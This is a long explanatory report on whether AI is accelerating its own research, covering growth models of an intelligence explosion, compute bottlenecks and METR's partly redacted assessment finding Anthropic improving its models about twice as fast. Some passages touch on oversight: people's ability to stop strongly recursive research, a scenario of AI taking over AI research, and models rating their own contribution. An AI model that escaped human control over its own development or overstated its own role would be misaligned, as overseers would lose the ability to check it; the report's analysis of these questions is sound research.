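These equations treat progress as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps. An AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do anything. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether there can be an asymptote.

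If *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously according to the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time measured in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If each pass instead takes a year and adds *A*² at the end, *A* is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million in the following years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but *A* is finite on every date because only a finite number of passes have happened and each added a finite amount.

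Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires two conditions. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and capability must grow without limit over those generations. The size of the gain from each generation matters little. If every generation took half as long as the one before, adding the same fixed amount of capability each time would be enough.

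He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about it in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research that makes computers faster, and computing speed doubles after two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

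But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, as before. The fifth also takes three months, so after four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase each year. After five years they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

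Some lower limit of this kind seems very likely. Ord estimates that loops relevant to AI take from seconds (an agent rewriting its own harness) to months (a better way of training) to decades (a new generation of chip-making technology). The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI takes over from people, then settle into very fast exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off.

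This makes a takeoff within days much less plausible. If a pass takes even a few weeks, one or two passes would have to produce most of the rise to superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence against a takeoff within months or a few years. Ord himself warns that a tenfold speedup in AI research would be dangerous even if the curve kept its ordinary shape, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

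### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in a 2017 essay that science is already a self-improving system. Discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. But he thought scientific progress had stayed roughly steady while the resources used for science had grown exponentially. He expected self-improving AI to run into the same diminishing returns.

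There is good evidence that research gets harder. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Nick Bloom and three other economists on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They found that maintaining this pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, with similar trends in other industries.

Bloom's team found an 18-fold increase in research effort between 1971 and the mid-2010s, which is only about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of chip density.

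This ratio also measures the balance between λ and β. In Jones's model, technology grows at a steady percentage only if λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of technology, so the growth of technology divided by the growth of effort is λ/β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the general form of this ratio the return to research. The ratio is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. On these figures, if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, chips would have improved faster and faster.

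That didn't happen because a better chip doesn't produce more engineers. In human science, more knowledge only weakly increases the number of people who can use it, so Chollet's history doesn't show what happens when that link is strong. It also doesn't show what the ratio is for AI software, where it could be much lower than for chips.

His history does show that partial automation may not set off an explosion. Computers took over most scientific calculation decades ago, yet people still had to choose the questions, build the equipment and interpret the results. Philosophers who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion also point to such bottlenecks, and Amdahl's law supports their argument.

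Cunningham and colleagues show how this could end an acceleration in AI progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a thousand times more efficient saves less than another $5 million. Some parts can also be improved only up to a limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips already use half of what the hardware can do, even a perfect programmer can only double their efficiency. AI progress might therefore come in what the economists call growth spurts, each of which ends unless AI can also improve whatever has become the bottleneck.

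### Can more AI researchers make up for too few chips?

Testing a new way to train an AI takes computing power. In the simple model above, compute only runs the AI researchers. If their experiments need compute too, a company could have a million brilliant researchers waiting for the same chips.

How much this matters again depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between research labour and compute. The elasticity is 2 if companies use 2% more compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Above 1, the two inputs are good substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and adding more of one without the other soon stops helping.

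If compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weight, multiplying research labour by 100 raises effective research effort about 30-fold when the elasticity is 2, and further labour keeps raising it. When the elasticity is 0.5, the case that matches Amdahl's law, effort never quite doubles, however much labour is added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the case where AI can fully replace human researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed. With an elasticity above 1, growth becomes explosive if λ is larger than β, as in the simple model. With an elasticity below 1, growth becomes explosive only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

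They then tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two estimates point in opposite directions.

The first estimate used compute per employee. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

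The second estimate allowed for the growth in the size of the leading models. If an experiment is useful only when it is close to the scale of the latest models, researchers need a certain number of large experiments. A company whose compute grows 100-fold while its models take 100 times as much compute to train can run no more of these than before. On this assumption, the price of experiments has risen faster than wages, yet companies have kept paying for them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

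The data can't show which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was off by a constant factor, neither elasticity would change, but if the true ratio drifted over the decade, both could. The first version has better data behind it, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the models shouldn't have changed the answer.

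Compute is therefore a serious possible limit, but sceptics have not yet shown that it will stop the loop. Even a firm limit might be some way off. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could only double because compute and labour had equal weight. If compute had a weight of 1%, unlimited labour could raise research effort up to 100-fold. AI might also become better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work at large scale, which would allow more research to be done with each chip.

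AI researchers disagree about this too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some who raised it saw an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

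Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also chose to join firms that have a commercial reason to sound confident. Academics told the interviewers that academic culture rewards scepticism, and that colleagues might see someone who discussed an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, so the study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many are on each side.

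### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel changed his mind in 2026 about whether AI can speed up AI research, after seeing AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects similar progress in AI research.

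Models have mostly done well at proving things and finding counterexamples, and there is little evidence that they can ask deep new questions. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas would teach mathematicians little, but it could be very valuable to an AI company. His example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

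Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel as saying that AI already works about ten times as fast as people. Since it doesn't stop for nights or weekends, he expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking answers. A computer can often check a formal proof with little computing power, but testing a training method requires training a model. Patel and a student at Princeton ran one such project to find out whether better data or better model designs had done more to improve *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Patel puts the computing cost at somewhere between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. Fifty times as many ideas would cost fifty times as much to test this way, unless the AI were also much better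 at choosing which ones to test.

Small tests can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues include one estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of the leading models. If that is right, small experiments don't show the full value of some ideas, and an automated researcher that relied on them might discard some of the best ideas.

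Other evidence supports part of Patel's argument. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where something reliable checks the result, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, and worst where the model has to judge itself. Nearly all the papers study what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed outside standard. Hardly any let the system rewrite the standard too. People are still needed to choose which problems deserve attention. But the survey covers only published work, so it could easily miss the most advanced methods inside AI companies.

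In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 of the 25 researchers made a similar distinction between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since generating lots of ideas is easy.

Training data could be another bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains the optimistic case, in which AI writes its own mathematics problems, keeps those whose answers pass a check and trains the next model on them. This is much harder for skills that have no reliable check. Patel's project found that better data had contributed more to pretraining than better model designs. He takes this as good news for automation, because most of the improvement in public data sets came from better filtering and better artificial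 data, which are jobs for a machine-learning researcher. But this evidence is about pretraining and doesn't show that AI could produce good training data for a skill such as negotiating a contract.

The loop could therefore speed up some skills and leave others behind. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy accelerating to match. A dramatic curve could also come from a limited skill. Ord notes that a measure such as METR's time horizon would go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test, even if it still couldn't learn a new job. Patel expects a narrow acceleration to turn into a broad one. This is the main gap in his argument, because success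 in mathematics doesn't show that it would.

### How strong is the loop now?

AI already contributes to AI research, so in a loose sense the loop exists. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, thinks people are too quick to treat this as the start of an intelligence explosion. Writing in a personal capacity on his blog Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes *weak recursion*, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from *strong recursion*, in which the technology plans and develops its successor without them. Weak recursion is common. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball believes strong recursion has never happened. He sees even METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, the most detailed look at AI research inside a company, as evidence of weak recursion.

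The distinction matters for control, because people who set the goals and check the results have a chance to stop the research. It matters less for speed, which in the growth equations depends on how much a better AI raises research output, whoever chooses the tasks. Weak recursion could produce a rapid acceleration if people were needed for only a small part of the work. If new ideas became harder to find fast enough, even strong recursion could stall. Ball himself thinks weak recursion might bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has yet seen.

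Several groups have tried to estimate whether this feedback loop could sustain itself. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from past progress in software that if AI fully automated AI research, the feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Their claim is about a future in which AI can do all of the research, so a weak loop today wouldn't refute it.

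According to Noahpinion, a 2026 analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. In Jones's model, though, this shows only that β is above zero, and an explosion would be impossible only if β were at least as large as λ.

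In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates from the best data he could find that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Cunningham and colleagues put the loop much closer to the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% gains compound to 2.4 times the productivity, compared with 4 times for 15% gains. They also see signs that the gain per point is rising.

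Nine is 60% of fifteen, so on this estimate the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam and the economists agree that it doesn't yet sustain itself, but their estimates of how far off it is differ by a factor of three to six.

That disagreement matters even if the loop never reaches the threshold. Suppose the loop's strength is 60% of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, and companies keep adding chips and staff at a steady rate. An outside improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.6% through the loop, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on. The total is 1%/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. If the loop stayed at that strength, algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without it. At 10% to 20% of the threshold, as Naam's figures imply, they would improve only 11% to 25% faster.

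The inputs to all these estimates are very uncertain. For example, the return to research depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year for all stages of training together. If research effort has tripled every year, roughly in line with the growth in staff and chips, the return is between about 1.1 and 2.1. Using the figure of 2.5-fold a year for pretraining alone would lower it to 0.8. These numbers give only the balance between λ and β. The loop's full strength also depends on how much research gains from better AI and how much AI gains from better algorithms.

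More precise measurements might still not settle it. With the same starting pace as before, the growth equation puts *A* at 7.2 after three years if *r* is 0.95 and at 9.0 if *r* is 1.05. Nobody measures AI capability well enough to tell those apart with confidence, yet the first curve's growth rate gradually falls, while the second curve has a vertical asymptote after 29 years. Ord adds that even a reliable measurement of *r* today wouldn't show whether *r* will stay the same, since returns can rise or fall later.

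Well-informed people disagree about the odds. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both think it is high enough that governments and companies need a plan.

Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because the 9% figure relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. For a better estimate, Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

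## What do measurements inside the AI companies show?

If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. For most of 2026, sceptics could answer that the public figures showed steady progress and no sign of a feedback loop. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from AI. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, so their conclusions depend largely on how far they trust METR and on what else could explain the numbers it was allowed to publish.

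### The case that nothing unusual is happening

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared Good's hypothesis with the record up to November 2025 and found "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. When researchers tried to make a system improve itself, the gains were modest for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People devised every major change in AI system design between 2023 and 2025, and they also chose the goals and the data. El Louadi, of a management institute in Tunis, concludes that talk of superintelligence mainly distracts the public from lost jobs, surveillance and the handful of companies that control most of the computing power.

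The two charts El Louadi offers in support are weak. The first shows smooth progress since 2012 with no upward bend, but he calculated the models' error from the growth in training compute, using a known relationship between the two, instead of plotting measured results. A line calculated from compute alone would look the same even if AI had been speeding up the invention of better algorithms. The second chart shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The best models were already scoring around 90%, so another gain of 16 points was impossible.

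His point about autonomy is better. By then, no system had designed, tested and trained a better successor without people, and none had done so a year later. In Ball's terms, this is evidence against strong recursion but little evidence for or against the weak kind.

Naam's September 2026 article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* makes a stronger case with newer data, including the public Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Growth sped up in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out, and has since been about 14 points a year. It was only slightly faster between GPT-5 and Astra, at about 16 points a year. Yet by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. If that had made research much faster, growth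 in the scores should have sped up again.

Naam also read OpenAI's results on tasks from its own research as roughly flat. That reading looks much weaker now, because OpenAI reports that its agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. The steady public index was stronger evidence for Naam's view.

In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's previous trend on AECI, the company's own version of Epoch's index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested two mundane explanations. Mythos seemed to belong to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, so the company may have used more compute than its trend implied. In that case, later models would improve more slowly again. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its scores compared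 with Epoch's. Testing the first explanation requires Anthropic's compute figures, which the company doesn't publish.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on measurements from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute in many areas, past estimates of how quickly algorithms had improved, headcounts, staff surveys and the cost of running AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

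METR would have found a large acceleration surprising. Research gets harder as it advances, and much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input. After seeing the data, the team still disagreed, but most people who worked on the project thought Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

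The main public evidence is AECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the new rate, scores rise almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate.

That interval covers only the statistical noise in one analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

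An acceleration by a factor of 1.1 would be barely noticeable, whereas a factor of 2.9 would fit almost three years of progress into one. The benchmarks behind the index also consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR had no comparable measure for the messier work that models still do badly. Chan and Huamani say in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this is one of METR's own reasons for thinking it might be overstating the change.

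### Why the public index looks steadier

Epoch can only score models that people outside the company can use. METR also had results for three unreleased ones, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5.

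A delay between training and release makes outsiders underestimate a recent acceleration. When progress is steady, the delay matters little because outsiders see the same rate of progress, only later. Suppose an index used to rise by 14 points a year, the rate doubled exactly twelve months ago, and every model comes out six months after training. People inside the company have seen the index rise by 28 points in the past year. The public has seen six months at the old rate (7 points) and six at the new one (14 points), for a total of 21. Outsiders would estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.5, when the true factor was 2.

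The two lines also track different models. Epoch's usual chart follows the best model from any company, while AECI, as METR used it, follows Anthropic's. If a company that was behind catches up, its line gets steeper, but the industry's line hardly changes.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks something like this explains most of METR's finding. A comment on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's report, points out that the 2024 acceleration in the public index happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's line became about twice as steep when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed straight. Anthropic's line didn't change until late 2025, when it also became about twice as steep. That change shows even in Epoch's public scores, without any secret models. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because in 2024 they weren't good enough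 to help much. Anthropic's speed-up could come from the same change in training methods, a year later.

Of the objections to METR's reading that use only public data, this is the best. If it is right, Anthropic's progress should continue in a straight line at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. A strengthening loop would make progress speed up further. One year of such noisy scores isn't enough to tell which is happening, though METR did see some evidence that certain growth rates had recently risen again.

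### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that bigger training runs didn't cause the pace to double. Anthropic's runs have kept growing, but they were also growing before October 2025, and that growth was already contributing to the old pace. To double the pace, training compute would have had to start growing faster, but METR had the figures and found that it hadn't. This answers the suggestion that the jump with Mythos came only from a temporary burst of spending on a larger model, at least as an explanation for the whole year.

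The finding covers only the compute used for training. A company that increases its training compute at a steady rate can still use much more for experiments and for running agents. Running twice as many agents takes roughly twice as many chips, so some of the apparent effect of better AI could come from buying more hardware. This affects whether the loop can continue, because a company can improve its software faster than it can build data centres.

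METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times what it was, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, and AI's share of that is 0.72. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace. If the true acceleration were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about a quarter of the old pace, and if it were 3 times, the contribution would exceed the old pace. The 80% is only a guess, so these calculations show little more than how wide the range is.

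METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, because it thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only as of October 2026. For both to be true, the effect of the other causes must have faded, or AI's contribution must have grown much larger than theirs. That is possible, since the models improved a lot over the year. But the material Anthropic removed from the public version includes METR's reasons for believing this.

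In the assessment, METR also looked for anything that might soon slow Anthropic down. It saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that its current view is right.

### How far can outsiders rely on METR?

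METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to state its conclusions and publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could or couldn't discuss. The public version leaves out METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and its analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

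Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His reason for the redactions is sensible, but a company could also use it to remove evidence that points the other way, and readers would not be able to tell.

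The timing adds to the suspicion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was planning to list its shares later in November, in what could be the largest share listing ever. Investors may well pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. But an acceleration is awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and it can trigger obligations under Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

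Anthropic's public risk report from August suggests that the second motive was at least as strong. In it, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, and the company was already preparing to sell shares. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

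Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI and not, say, faster growth in compute. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for the share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

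METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than the main assessment released the same day. METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had some conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of the company's models for the work. One member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that connection reviewed that person's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access, and acknowledges that criticising the redactions could reduce that goodwill. Anthropic cancelled one planned check, of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

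In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence didn't support the report's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons. This past criticism makes it unlikely that METR simply repeated what Anthropic wanted, but METR could still have been misled by the data it was shown, since Anthropic supplied nearly all of it.

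### What people believe about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees give much larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model reported on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them without much thought, and a person who works 12 times faster doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster. One of METR's own experiments also gave it reason to be wary.

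In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and gave the results in its February 2026 progress report. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many programmers also held back tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial would have missed some of the benefit. METR thought AI had probably become more useful than these figures suggested.

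The programmers in the first trial thought a task took 80% of the normal time when it took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the 12-fold figure is inflated by the same factor, the real speedup is 8-fold. But there's no reason to expect the same error every time, and large multiples are probably harder to judge than small ones. A researcher might count an analysis that would have taken three weeks by hand as three weeks saved, even if nobody would have bothered to do it that way.

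Surveys outside Anthropic give smaller numbers. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median answers were that AI tools had made people three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR thinks even these answers may be too high. They do show that people distinguish between speed and value when asked about both, and the polls at Anthropic apparently didn't ask about both.

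In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if each line is as good and as concise as before, an eightfold increase implies, under every standard economic model he tried, that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Other people at METR disagree with him. The condition about quality is demanding, given that programmers on GitHub who wrote 17 times as much code with AI released only 1.3 times as much software.

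In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a precise definition of the fourfold gain then being claimed. The gain is fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without getting tired, on everything from coding to meetings. The author thought it very unlikely that the models of the time were worth that much.

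### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

Cotra used a different method and reached a number close to the staff's. She started with METR's conclusion that progress has doubled and estimated how much faster researchers must have become to cause it.

Progress has two sources, larger training runs and better algorithms. Call the growth rate from training compute *c* and the growth rate from algorithms *s*. Total growth used to be *c* + *s*, and has now doubled to 2*c* + 2*s*. Since *c* hasn't changed, algorithms must now be contributing *c* + 2*s*. Relative to what they contributed before, that is

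(*c* + 2*s*)/*s* = 2 + *c*/*s*.

If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must be improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Because some of the acceleration may not come from AI, Cotra works with a range of 2 to 3.

Cotra then assumes that labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress, so the speed of progress grows with the square root of labour when that compute stays the same. Doubling that speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. She raises the 9 to about 10 because several months at the higher pace have already used up some of the easier ideas.

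A tenfold gain of this kind is more than a company would get by hiring ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate effort. Cotra compares the gain to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

The result depends most on the square-root assumption. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, as in the earlier example where no amount of labour could even double research output, AI labour alone could not have made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, either chips have limited Anthropic's research less than that example suggests, or the company has sharply increased its compute for experiments. The public report doesn't include enough information to tell which.

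Cotra points out that her figure of 10 is surprisingly close to the staff's 12. The agreement is weak evidence, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and theirs comes from a quick poll.

### How much of the research do the models do?

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds them up mainly as an assistant. Models can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a new model, though the researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

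In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the share would be too high if they overrate their role. The index is also consistent with METR's findings, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work while people still make the most important decisions, such as what to train next and which of many promising results will hold up at full scale.

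Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This kind of work suits AI best because a program can check the result. The figures are Anthropic's own, and nobody has audited them.

OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next goal is an automated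 AI researcher by March 2028.

An independent test gave the models less direction. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers read the results and rejected both. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

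Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and Anthropic's internal models are newer than either of these. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic. An AI that can do the engineering but can't produce an acceptable paper is a very useful assistant, and it may be enough to double a company's pace while the company still depends on people.

### Forecasts before and after the assessment

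Cotra regards METR's assessment as the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face. If the acceleration compounds, what she calls the naive extrapolation of the recent trend puts superintelligence less than a year away. That is much earlier than most researchers outside the companies had projected, including the *AI 2027* team, whose 2025 scenario has AI taking over AI research during 2027.

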